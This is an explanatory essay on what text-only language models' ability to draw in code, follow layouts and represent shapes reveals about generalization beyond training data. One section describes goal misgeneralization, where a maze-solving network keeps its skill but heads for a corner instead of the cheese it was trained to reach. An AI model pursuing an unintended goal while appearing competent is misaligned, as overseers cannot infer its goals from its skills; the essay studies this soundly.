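# What text-only models' visual, spatial and physical abilities show about generalization beyond training

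## What it means to test a text-trained model on pictures and space

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a sequence. Developers train it on very large collections of writing and program code. A text-only model is one whose training data contained only writing and code, with no images, sound or sensor readings. Such models can still write programs that draw recognizable pictures, find routes through mazes typed out as text, and supply useful structure to systems that process photographs. Researchers call this cross-modal transfer, which means using what a system learned in one modality (a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or movement) in another.

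These abilities are evidence about how far a model's learning extends beyond its training data, which matters because no training set covers every situation the model will meet in use. Pictures and space are convenient to test because a text-only model has never received an image, and anyone can check whether a drawing resembles a cat or a route runs through a wall. It is less clear whether the way skills generalize is also evidence about how goals and values generalize. Much of the interest in these experiments among people who work on AI safety comes from this question.

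### Tokens and prediction

A language model receives text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which may become *un*, *believ* and *able*. A program called a tokenizer translates between text and tokens, using a fixed vocabulary that developers derive from a body of text before training. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of text-only models, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The network receives each token as an index number in its vocabulary and never receives the shapes of the letters, so it can learn that the letter O is round only from text about the letter O.

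During training, the model takes the beginning of a passage and assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.69 if *p* was one half and 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. To write, the model picks a token using its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. Prediction improves with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used for training. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes this improvement as almost law-like.

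This procedure doesn't refer to space, but a good deal of the text on the internet does, and in some of that text the next token depends on spatial relationships.

### One picture as four strings

The English sentence "A red circle sits above a blue square" is one way to turn a simple picture into a string. It gives the shapes, their colours and their relative position but no measurements, so a reader cannot tell how large the shapes are, how far apart they are or which shade of red the circle is.

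Words can carry much of what matters in a picture. In *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data*, Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) replaced photographs with the tags people had given them on the photo site Flickr, and blanked out the name of the correct category wherever it appeared. Given the tags and three labelled examples per category, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the correct category out of 86 in 69.8 per cent of cases. GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, scored 90.1 per cent on the photographs without any examples. The gap understates what vision contributes, because the people who wrote the tags had access to the photographs and had already done the hardest part of seeing.

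The same picture in SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates and colours, might look like this:

```
<svg width="100" height="100">
  <circle cx="50" cy="25" r="15" fill="red"/>
  <rect x="35" y="55" width="30" height="30" fill="blue"/>
</svg>
```

This code gives exact measurements, but a reader has to infer the words "above" and "square" from them. SVG measures the vertical coordinate down from the top edge, so the circle, with its centre at 25 and a radius of 15, ends at 40, and the other shape begins at 55, which places it below the circle. That shape is a square because its width and height are equal. If a web page gives the English sentence before this code, a model that reaches the rectangle's vertical coordinate already has the word "above" and the circle's centre and radius. It will incur a smaller penalty if it puts most of its probability on numbers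 greater than 40. Next-token prediction therefore rewards a little geometry wherever this kind of text occurs, though the model may learn either a general rule or a stock of typical numbers.

A grid of characters, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for background, gives the picture a visible layout:

```
.RR.
RRRR
RRRR
.RR.
....
BBBB
BBBB
BBBB
BBBB
```

A person can take in this grid at a glance. A language model receives its rows one after another in a single line, so each cell is five characters away from the cell directly below it (four cells and a line break). The tokenizer may also merge RRRR into one token but split .RR. into several, so that the distance between vertical neighbours, counted in tokens, varies. The grid roughly preserves the outlines and the arrangement, but it loses the names, the exact curve of the circle and, in most typefaces, the equal sides of the square, because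 characters are taller than they are wide.

Pixel values come last. A program can render the SVG file on a white background at 100 by 100 pixels and record the red, green and blue content of each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, which produces a string of 30,000 numbers. The string starts with more than 3,000 copies of 255 before the first red pixel, and vertically adjacent pixels are 300 numbers apart. It preserves the picture's whole appearance but doesn't name or mark any object or edge.

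These differences explain why most experiments use code. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) noted that models could write out pixel values only to a limited extent, whereas code is concise and already in their training data. GPT-4 had earlier drawn a unicorn by writing code, which suggested the approach. Sharma and colleagues use "text" to mean every kind of string on the internet, including natural language and program code. One drawback of testing models on programs taken from the web is that comments, printed messages and variable names can reveal what a program draws. If a function is called draw_snowman, a model can name the picture without working out the geometry.

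### The dispute over meaning

Researchers have long disagreed about whether text alone can teach a model what words mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that it cannot, because they define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which is something outside language. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies in other people's conversations, but could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. In another of their examples, a system trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, replied that reference to objects is only one, optional, part of meaning. For example, a postage stamp is something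 people pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter gets delivered, and a stamp made of glass would still be a stamp. Such relations leave traces in text because people's concepts produced the text. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), replied instead that a model's words may refer to things through the history of the texts it learned from, as a person's words can refer to someone long dead. In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), roughly half of the natural language processing researchers who took part accepted that training on text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

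A more recent contribution puts a number on the sceptical side. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, start from the uncertainty about a speaker's intended meaning *M* that remains once a listener has the utterance *U* but not the context *C*. In the notation of information theory,

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*).

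The term H(*M* | *U*, *C*) is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who shares the context. The term I(*M*; *C* | *U*) is the ambiguity left by the words that the context would resolve. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the larger this sum is, the lower the ceiling on how well any network, given any amount of text, can recover the meaning from the words alone. When a builder shouts "Slab!", for example, the word alone doesn't show whether the builder is naming a slab or asking for one.

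The limit should affect some kinds of text more than others. It is severe for a phrase like "that one over there" and slight for the SVG file above, whose characters specify almost everything that matters about the picture. Experimenters can also score a drawing or a route without first deciding which theory of meaning is right.

### Four ways a test can differ from training

Machine-learning researchers call a test out of distribution when its data come from a different distribution than the training data. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* why such tests matter in practice: in many applications, nobody can collect training data distributed exactly like what the system will encounter in use. A sentence about a dog can be new without being out of distribution for a model trained on millions of sentences about dogs, so it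 is useful to specify how a test differs from training. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), Hupkes and colleagues classify studies of language systems by several such criteria, including whether a test requires new compositions of known parts or a move to a new domain. Four differences matter most for pictures, space and values.

The format of a test may be unfamiliar to the model. The circle and square are common content, but they could be given in an invented notation that lists columns before rows and is rare or absent in the training data. In other tests, the combination may be unfamiliar even though every part is well known, as in a request to draw a cake in the shape of a car. In both cases the model still receives and returns tokens from the same vocabulary, even if the output looks like a picture to a person.

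An unfamiliar input channel is a more drastic change. Engineers can attach an image encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), and pass those vectors into a language model where representations of words normally enter. The model then processes input that no tokenizer produced. Giving a model vectors from a photograph therefore tests it further from its training data than asking it to draw in SVG, though both may be called vision experiments.

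Last, the choice a system faces may be unfamiliar even though the format, the parts and the channel are all ordinary. This happens when the system must choose between two outcomes that always occurred together in training. A test of values usually needs a choice of this kind. If honesty always earned approval during training, a new question on which honesty again earns approval cannot show which of the two the system favours.

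A single test often differs from the training data in several ways, and researchers can overestimate all of these differences. The common cause is contamination, which means that the training data contains the test items or very similar material. A maze that looks new to the experimenter may closely resemble one on a programming site. To guard against this when testing whether models could recognize drawings in code, Sharma and colleagues had people make new drawings and recorded each one as a program.

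### Skills, concepts and goals

A skill, a concept or a goal may carry over beyond training. A skill is an ability to produce a certain kind of result, such as a route that avoids walls. A concept here is an internal representation that a model uses to recognize or produce instances of one kind of thing. A goal is an outcome that a system's choices consistently favour, including outside its training. People tend to assume that the three go together, because a hungry person who can find the kitchen and knows what cheese is will usually get the cheese.

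A small maze-solving network, which is not a language model, shows them separately. Langosco and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, the training procedure scores them, and high-scoring attempts become more likely. The network received images of mazes and earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which during training always lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. In many of the others, it navigated competently to the corner, past the turning that led to the cheese.

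This is hard to explain by a lack of information about where the cheese was, because Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, about halfway through the network whose activity tracked the cheese's location. The network also used these channels. When the experimenters replaced their activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value was often enough to send the network to a spot the experimenters chose.

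The network could navigate mazes and had a working representation of the cheese, but it had no consistent goal of reaching it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursued different goals depending on the maze, and was more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for the general pattern in which a system keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. One small network cannot show how often this happens in large language models. It does show that we cannot determine a system's goal from evidence that it has transferred a skill, or even a concept that it uses, to a new situation.

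### Finding a model trained only on text

A clean test of cross-modal transfer needs a model that has never trained on images, and fewer of the most capable models now meet that condition. This became a problem with GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues used the version that accepts only text, but Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may have been trained on images as well as text, regardless of which inputs it accepts. Results from GPT-4 are therefore weaker evidence about learning from text than results from models whose developers state that the training data were text only.

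Strict tests now rely mostly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI states that it trained gpt-oss on a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. Even among open-weight models, text-only ones are becoming rarer. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash, its flagship text-only model, with multimodal abilities added. DeepSeek's release list (2026) dates the next model in the line, V4.1-Flash, to September 10, and the company's page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face lists that model as taking both images and text.

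Outsiders cannot confirm from a model's weights alone that it was trained only on text. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers also release the training data and code. Most open models are not open-source in this sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open source. For most models, then, outsiders have to trust the developer's statement that the model is text-only, and they cannot search the training data for drawings or mazes like those in a test.

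The label also covers models trained on more than next-token prediction. After the initial training, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss to solve problems and use tools, including one that runs Python code. Cheng and Cotterell observe that human ratings, which developers now routinely use in such later training, carry information about successful communication that raw text lacks. Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings, and most text-only models in use today have had other training as well. To find out what prediction alone can teach, an experimenter has to test a version of the model from before this further training.

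## Drawing pictures by writing code

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at Microsoft, asked an early version to draw a unicorn. The model produced only text, so he asked for a program in TikZ, a language for adding diagrams to typeset documents. This American Life's radio documentary *Greetings, People Of Earth* describes a drawing with an oval body, four rectangles for legs with small squares for hooves, a mane, an oval head and a tiny yellow triangle for the horn. The drawing was poor, but people recognized it at once as a unicorn.

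Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 had a concept of a unicorn, including its parts and how they fit together. The model could instead have memorized someone's program. Bubeck argued on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that nobody would draw a unicorn in a language made for mathematical documents, so there was none online to memorize. Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?* reports a second argument from Bubeck, that the drawing was too crude to be a copy. Neither argument is strong, because Bubeck did not know exactly what was in GPT-4's training data and people post plenty of crude drawings.

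Bubeck's colleague Ece Kamar also suspected that GPT-4 had memorized a unicorn, so the researchers ran a more informative test. They deleted the lines of code that drew the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, and gave the edited program to a new session of GPT-4 with a request to add a horn. According to This American Life, the model put it on the head. A memorized program would have the horn at fixed coordinates, which were now at the wrong end of the animal, so the model had to identify the head and its position from the edited code. That would have been easier if the code still contained comments naming the parts. The test also produced only one picture, from a model that may have had images in its training data, so it could not show how often text-only models succeed.

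### Drawing, recognizing and correcting

Sharma and colleagues measured this by asking models to draw items from three lists of increasing difficulty: 1,500 arrangements of simple shapes, 1,000 common objects, and 1,000 captions that people had written for photographs of everyday scenes. Three OpenAI models (text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) drew the items in four programming languages. Several other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, could not reliably write drawing programs that ran.

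To score the drawings, the researchers used CLIP, a network trained to judge how well a caption fits an image. For each drawing, they ranked a list of captions by fit and recorded the correct caption's percentile, so that random drawings would score 50 and a perfect set 100. These scores correlated well with human judgments (0.82).

The models did best on shapes and worst on scenes. Some successful drawings combined things that rarely occur together, such as a birthday cake in the shape of a car. Others arranged objects correctly, such as a row of bicycles side by side. The drawings generally lacked texture and exact outlines, and objects that should have touched often did not. All the models had trouble drawing digits in every language, possibly because programs normally display a 7 by specifying the character and leaving its outline to a font, so code containing digits rarely describes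 their shapes.

The models were much worse at recognizing drawings than at producing them. They were given the programs recorded from people's new drawings and had to choose the right description of each from five, so guessing would score 20 per cent. GPT-4 scored 23.4 per cent on 162 object drawings and 21.2 per cent on 113 scenes, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 did clearly better than guessing only on scenes, at 38.0 per cent. The models failed most on drawings that showed a thing in an unusual way, even when they could draw that thing well. A person who can draw a bicycle can nearly always recognize one, so this gap suggests that the models drew partly by relying on standard ways of depicting things.

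The models could also improve their drawings. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly gave a model its own code, told it that the code did not represent the object accurately, and asked for a better version. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5 drew almost as well as GPT-4. Revising worked better than choosing the best of 20 separate attempts, so the improvement did not come only from having many tries. The feedback did not specify what was wrong with the picture, so any added detail came from the model's training and the code it was given. A first attempt therefore understates what a model can draw.

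The last experiment used the drawings to train a vision system. The researchers blended the language models' roughly 80,000 pictures in random groups of six to make 1.3 million images. They trained an image network on these, without labels, to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. They then froze the network and trained only a final layer on labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

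The system classified 36.16 per cent of test photographs correctly, compared with 4.36 per cent for an untrained network with the same kind of final layer and 55.59 per cent for a network trained on real photographs of places. Leaving out GPT-4's drawings lowered the system's accuracy only to 33.60 per cent, so the result hardly depends on whether GPT-4 had learned from images.

But much of this improvement requires no knowledge of objects, because a network trained on fractals, which depict nothing, reached 23.86 per cent. Training on Shaders-21k, a collection of richly textured abstract images generated by human-written programs, gave 44.83 per cent alone and 46.03 per cent when mixed with the language models' drawings. The drawings outperformed other program-generated images only as part of this mixture, to which they added 1.2 percentage points, although MIT CSAIL's *Understanding the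 visual knowledge of language models*, a news article from the researchers' own laboratory, credits the drawings with the better performance. The classifier's results also do not show whether the language models memorized or invented their drawings, since 80,000 memorized drawings might have trained it just as well.

### Drawing the same object upside down

A model that relies on memorized drawing programs should do worse when it has to draw the same object in an orientation that few programs use. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* with 100 objects taken from emoji. They asked for each object upright, flipped upside down, and rotated by 90 and 180 degrees. The models wrote in Processing, a language for visual art. In the prompt, the researchers forbade its built-in commands for rotating and scaling, so the models had to work out new coordinates. On a canvas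 400 units high, for example, a flip moves the centre of a circle from 100 units below the top edge to 300. The researchers reversed each flip or rotation before showing the pictures to human raters.

Raters accepted 82 per cent of GPT-4's upright drawings, but only 57 per cent of the flipped ones, 59 per cent of those rotated by 90 degrees and 53 per cent of those rotated by 180. Telling the model to think step by step did not close the gap. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude did much worse on upright drawings, and their acceptance rates fell by more than a third in every altered condition.

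To check whether a model had understood the request, Wu and colleagues also asked it to draw a line along the top of the picture, which should end up at the bottom after a flip. GPT-4 placed the line correctly in 99 per cent of flipped drawings, so it had understood what a flip was. It did so in only 55 per cent of the 90-degree rotations, which makes the rotation results harder to interpret.

The fall was much larger for objects with a usual way up, such as a house. GPT-4's success rate on these halved, from 89.5 per cent upright to 44.9 per cent flipped. For objects without a usual way up, it fell only from 72.1 to 68.6 per cent. Raters accepted those objects in any orientation, so ignoring the instruction to flip them did not lower the success rate. Much of the overall fall therefore probably comes from drawings that GPT-4 did not turn properly. Asked for an upside-down house and penguin,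 for instance, it drew them upright. In other cases, such as a cake and a unicorn, the drawing was worse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual version of a task. They note that the web probably contains some rotated drawings, so the gap could be larger for truly new orientations. But some of the errors may come from the extra arithmetic that a flip requires for every shape. People might also do worse under time pressure, though Wu and colleagues expect people would manage with enough time.

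### Separating code-writing from layout

A model may draw badly because it has no good arrangement of shapes to draw, or because it has one but fails to express it in code. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) uses a pair of tasks designed to distinguish these causes. It tests eight open-weight models trained on text and code, with 8 to 34 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, so their scores do not indicate how well the largest text-only models would draw.

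Nedungadi and colleagues had the models draw on a grid of 24 by 24 cells, using six commands defined for the test: fill the background, colour one cell, or draw a rectangle, circle, line or polygon. They defined their own commands to avoid contamination. The web is full of SVG files, and some developers train models specifically to write them, so a good SVG drawing may be memorized. No programs for the new canvas existed online, but a model could still adapt a program it had memorized for one of the many graphics libraries that have commands for circles and rectangles.

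In the translation task, the prompt specified all the geometry. It might ask for a red circle centred at row 12, column 12, with a radius of 10 cells, and it never mentioned that the circle was a sun. The model only had to turn the description into commands. The score compares each part *Rᵢ* of the specified picture with *Gᵢ*, the area that the model drew for it, and averages over the *n* parts:

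score = (1/*n*) Σ |*Rᵢ* ∩ *Gᵢ*| / |*Rᵢ* ∪ *Gᵢ*|

Each fraction is the area the two have in common divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the prompt specifies a square and a rectangle 4 rows high and 5 columns wide. The model draws the square exactly, for a fraction of 1, but draws the rectangle one column too far to the right. The two versions of the rectangle share 16 cells and together cover 24, for a fraction of 0.67. The score is the average of the two fractions, about 0.83. If the model had left the rectangle out, the score would have been 0.5, below the pass mark of 0.6.

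Every model did very well, with average scores from 0.929 to 0.995, whereas shapes placed at random scored 0.072. The targets came from pictures that two models had already drawn, which might have made them easy, so the researchers generated 100 harder ones with up to 16 shapes. The two models tested on these still scored almost perfectly. On a set of hand-drawn icons, the same two models scored 1.000 when the icons contained only filled shapes but 0.731 when they included outlines, because the instructions had not explained how to draw an outline. In at least one icon, they drew solid discs instead of rings.

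The layout task left the arrangement to the model. The 150 prompts covered simple patterns, familiar things such as a sitting cat or a traffic light, and compositions such as a small hexagon inside a larger one. Each model tried every prompt 11 times. No prompt had a single correct picture, so two vision-language models (language models that also accept images) judged the results on a scale from 0 to 5. The table gives the first judge's ratings, and its last column shows how much each model's rating rose when it drew in SVG.

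| Model (billions of parameters) | Translation score (0 to 1) | Layout rating (0 to 5) | Gain from SVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 (32) | 0.993 | 3.57 | +0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32) | 0.994 | 3.44 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14) | 0.995 | 3.30 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 0.992 | 2.92 | +0.26 |
| GLM-4 (9) | 0.991 | 2.87 | +0.39 |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 0.980 | 2.41 | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.929 | 2.03 | +0.51 |
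| CodeLlama (34) | 0.984 | 1.75 | +0.76 |

CodeLlama translated a stated layout into drawing commands almost as accurately as the larger GLM-4, but its own layouts were rated only half as highly as GLM-4's. An inability to write the commands therefore cannot explain the difference. In 12 to 27 per cent of its attempts, depending on the type of prompt, CodeLlama produced little more than a single block of colour. Given ten attempts, however, it produced at least one picture that passed (a rating of 3 or more) for 69 per cent of prompts, compared with 92 or 93 per cent for the three best models.

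The ratings are more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring how good the pictures were. The second judge scored the pictures about 0.9 points higher on average than the first but ranked the eight models in the same order. Two people also compared 350 pairs of pictures and agreed on 70.6 per cent of them. In 74 pairs, both people chose the same winner and the first judge also had a preference. The judge chose the same picture as they did in 61 of those pairs.

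On average, compositions received higher ratings than familiar things (2.69 against 2.45), although the web surely has more drawings of cats than of nested hexagons. This fits poorly with the view that models mostly reproduce familiar drawings. Nedungadi and colleagues attribute the result to the coarse grid, on which a cat is hard to draw recognizably. The prompts for compositions also tend to state where things go, which makes them more like the translation task.

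### What a familiar format adds

The researchers then gave the same 150 prompts to the same models but asked for SVG. To keep the comparison fair, they reduced the SVG pictures to 24 by 24 cells before the judge rated them. The average rating rose by 0.37 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.47). Ratings rose for all eight models, though the gains for the two Qwen models were small enough to be due to chance.

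Nedungadi and colleagues suggest familiarity as the explanation, since the models had probably seen a lot of SVG in training and could not have seen the new canvas. The table fits this explanation. The models that did worst on the canvas generally gained most from SVG, as one would expect if they relied more on having seen similar code. But the SVG instructions also offered ellipses and curved paths, which the canvas lacked, and curves can improve a model's drawing of a cat whether or not it has memorized one. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of format changes the score, but not how much of the change is due to contamination.

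Studies that use only SVG or another common format may therefore overstate how well a model can arrange shapes in an unfamiliar format. But the effect is modest compared with the differences between models. The best and worst models were 1.82 points apart on the canvas, and the models ranked similarly in SVG.

### Whether a plan exists before the drawing

Nedungadi and colleagues looked for signs that the models represent a drawing's rough layout before they start, as a person might picture a scene before sketching it. They used a probe, a simple model trained to read a given quantity from a network's internal activity. They recorded this activity after each model had processed the prompt but before it had written any code, then trained the probe to predict how often the model's drawings for that prompt would fill each of 36 blocks of the canvas.

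A prompt like "a house on a hill" already reveals part of the layout, so the researchers compared the probe with a prediction based only on the words in the prompt. They scored both with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. The probe scored higher for all eight models, by 0.164 on average, so the models' internal activity contained some information about layout beyond a simple count of the words.

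For the larger GLM-4 and Gemma models, the researchers then split the layout into the average layout of the other seven models for the same prompt and the model's own differences from that average. The probe predicted the average fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.550 for GLM-4 and 0.573 for Gemma. It failed to predict the differences, scoring 0.005 and −0.005, although they were consistent enough from one attempt to the next that a perfect probe could have scored about 0.9.

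Before drawing, these two models represented roughly where anyone would put a house and a hill, but the probe found nothing specific to the picture they went on to draw. A more complex probe might, and this method measures only the overall layout. The next section covers how researchers look for parts of a drawing, such as eyes, by examining individual internal features.

If the model doesn't settle the details in advance, it must work them out as it writes. Nedungadi and colleagues tested this by cutting off a drawing program after its first shape, adding the model's own second shape in either its original position or a new one, and letting the model continue. Moving the shape changed only the numbers in the code that set its position. For instance, a rectangle that began at row 4 might now begin at row 13, with the same size and colour.

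The clearest results came from pictures that were complete when the second shape was in its original place. Gemma went on drawing in only 2.5 per cent of cases with the shape there, but in 41.2 per cent when it was moved to a place that the original picture had left empty. For GLM-4, the figure rose from 43.8 to 84.6 per cent. Smaller moves had smaller effects. Both models were therefore sensitive to where the shapes were, and changing a few digits could determine whether they treated a picture as finished.

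The results are less clear for what the models drew next. Gemma tended to fill the place where the shape should have been, but GLM-4 did not. Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models build a layout step by step, keeping track of the shapes so far, and do not simply carry out a fixed plan. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second because, as they note, a model with a plan should also treat a displaced shape as an error to correct. The evidence against a detailed plan comes mainly from the probe.

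### How much recall can explain

In the strongest version of the recall explanation, models adapt learned templates and need not copy whole programs. Programmers have published huge numbers of icons, diagrams and drawing exercises as code. A model trained on them could learn templates such as a circle with two triangles on top for a cat, or a square under a triangle for a house. Asked for a cat, it would retrieve the template, adjust the size and colours, and write it in the language the prompt required.

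This explains much of the evidence, including why the drawings are crude and conventional and why models fail to recognize unusual drawings of things they can draw. It fits the fall in GPT-4's success when objects had to be upside down, and the gain from switching to SVG. It could also explain why the probe found a layout common to all the models, since developers train them on much of the same web text. The results from the classifier trained on drawings fit it equally well.

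Memorized templates alone do not explain how models responded to coordinates they could not have memorized. A memorized drawing of a unicorn does not include the horn's position after the experimenters turn the animal around. In the translation task, the models placed up to 16 shapes exactly where a newly generated description specified. They also responded when an experimenter moved a shape in the models' code. GPT-4 drew more than half of the objects acceptably when flipped. This is hard to do with upright templates unless the training data also included flipped ones or the model could transform them. The car-shaped cake required combining two templates, but a few striking examples are weaker evidence than a success rate.

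These results show that text-only models can manipulate shapes and positions in formats and combinations unlike their training data, but not where a model learned what a cat looks like. It might have worked out the shape from prose about ears, whiskers and tails, or it might have learned it from code that draws cats, in which case drawing one in the test requires much less generalization. MIT CSAIL notes that researchers in the first large study could not examine this because they had no access to the models' training data. With an open-source model such as OLMo, experimenters could search the training data for drawings of each test object. They could also train two otherwise identical models, one with drawing code in its data and one without, and compare their drawings.

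## Recognizing pictures made of characters and code

GPT-4 could draw many objects that it failed to identify in code. This leaves open whether a language model has a single concept of an eye or separate habits for drawing and recognizing eyes. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside two of its Claude models for a concept that works across formats.

### How researchers find and steer features

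At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. The simplest way to find a concept of an eye would be to look for a single number, or neuron, that rises whenever the text concerns eyes. But individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common remedy, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, small network that rewrites the activations *x* as a longer list *h*, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and then tries to reconstruct *x* from that list:

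*h* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dh* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *c* are constant offsets, and σ is usually a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*hᵢ*|

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many entries of *h* at once, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of *h* gives the strength of one feature, a direction in the model's activity given by the matching column of *D*. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing. Researchers don't choose the features in advance. They name each one afterwards by examining the text that activates it, so a name like "eye" is an interpretation that could be wrong.

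Researchers can test a feature's name by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction in the activations while the model is writing. If the output changes as they would expect from the name, the feature influences what the model writes.

### One feature for eyes in three formats

For *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) had Claude make smiley faces in SVG code and in ASCII art, which is made of typed characters arranged in rows. They removed all comments and labels and gave the faces to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the model's features was active on the eyes in both pictures and on prose about eyes in several languages. The inputs had almost no tokens in common, since the eye was an @ sign in the ASCII art and a circle command in the SVG.

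The feature depended on context. An @ sign alone did not activate it, but two @ signs with an underscore and a forehead made of slashes did. In SVG, a circle for the face was enough context, but the feature stopped activating when the researchers moved the code for the eyes ahead of the code for the face. A Claude model processes text in order, so when it reaches a small black circle at the top of a file, it has no information about the face that comes later.

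SVG also paints later shapes over earlier ones, so a filled face placed after the eyes would hide them. A dog drawn by a person gives cleaner evidence. No nose feature was active when the nose came before the eyes in the code, but one became active when the researchers moved the nose after them.

Tarng and colleagues tested a more advanced model, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the dog drawings. It had features for eyes, nose and mouth that responded to both the SVG dog and the ASCII face. But the eye feature was also somewhat active on the ears and nose, and when the researchers moved the mouth away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature was most active on the dog's red collar. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. The eye feature only roughly meets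 that definition and might be better described as "a shape that could be an eye here".

To test steering, the researchers showed the Sonnet model the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a simple picture in a similar style. Without steering, it drew nearly the same face. When they subtracted a feature that normally makes the word "smile" more likely, it drew a frown, and at about half that strength it drew a straight mouth. Steering with the same feature also turned the ASCII smile into a frown. Adding a "cat" feature produced ears, whiskers and a muzzle. The researchers had found these features by looking at the model's activity on ordinary sentences, so features identified in prose also controlled the shapes the model drew.

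Tarng and colleagues call their work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. They present selected examples without success rates, so it is unclear how often such features respond correctly or how often steering fails.

Neither model can stand in for a text-only one. Tarng and colleagues do not state whether the models had trained on images, but *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested the finished Sonnet 4.5 on image input, so it had learned from images at some stage, possibly after the base version. The evidence for Haiku 3.5 is indirect. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) describes the preceding generation, Claude 3, as multimodal. Training on images may therefore have contributed to the shared eye feature. Repeating the experiment on gpt-oss or OLMo would show whether text alone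 can produce such a feature.

### How a model tracks its position along a line

A companion study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains in more detail how a model can extract layout from tokens. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. Suppose the limit is 40 characters and the current line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34. Six characters remain, but the next word, "fathers", needs eight with its space, so the line has to end. The model receives only token numbers, not the limit or any character counts, yet by the third line of a passage it predicted the breaks with high probability at every width from 15 to 150 characters.

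The model first estimates how many characters have passed since the last line break. It does this with attention heads, the parts of the network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The heads effectively multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer give a fairly good estimate (*R*² of 0.93), and 11 heads across the first two layers raise the *R*² to 0.97. The model measures previous lines in a similar way to find the line width.

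Other heads compare the two quantities to calculate how much space is left. Several heads are needed because one of them gives nearly the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this count. In a line of 42 characters, they replaced the activity that represented 42 with the average activity for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line. They also tested the symbol @@, which in listings of code changes marks a place where counting may need to restart. When they inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, some of the counting heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive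 were mainly code symbols.

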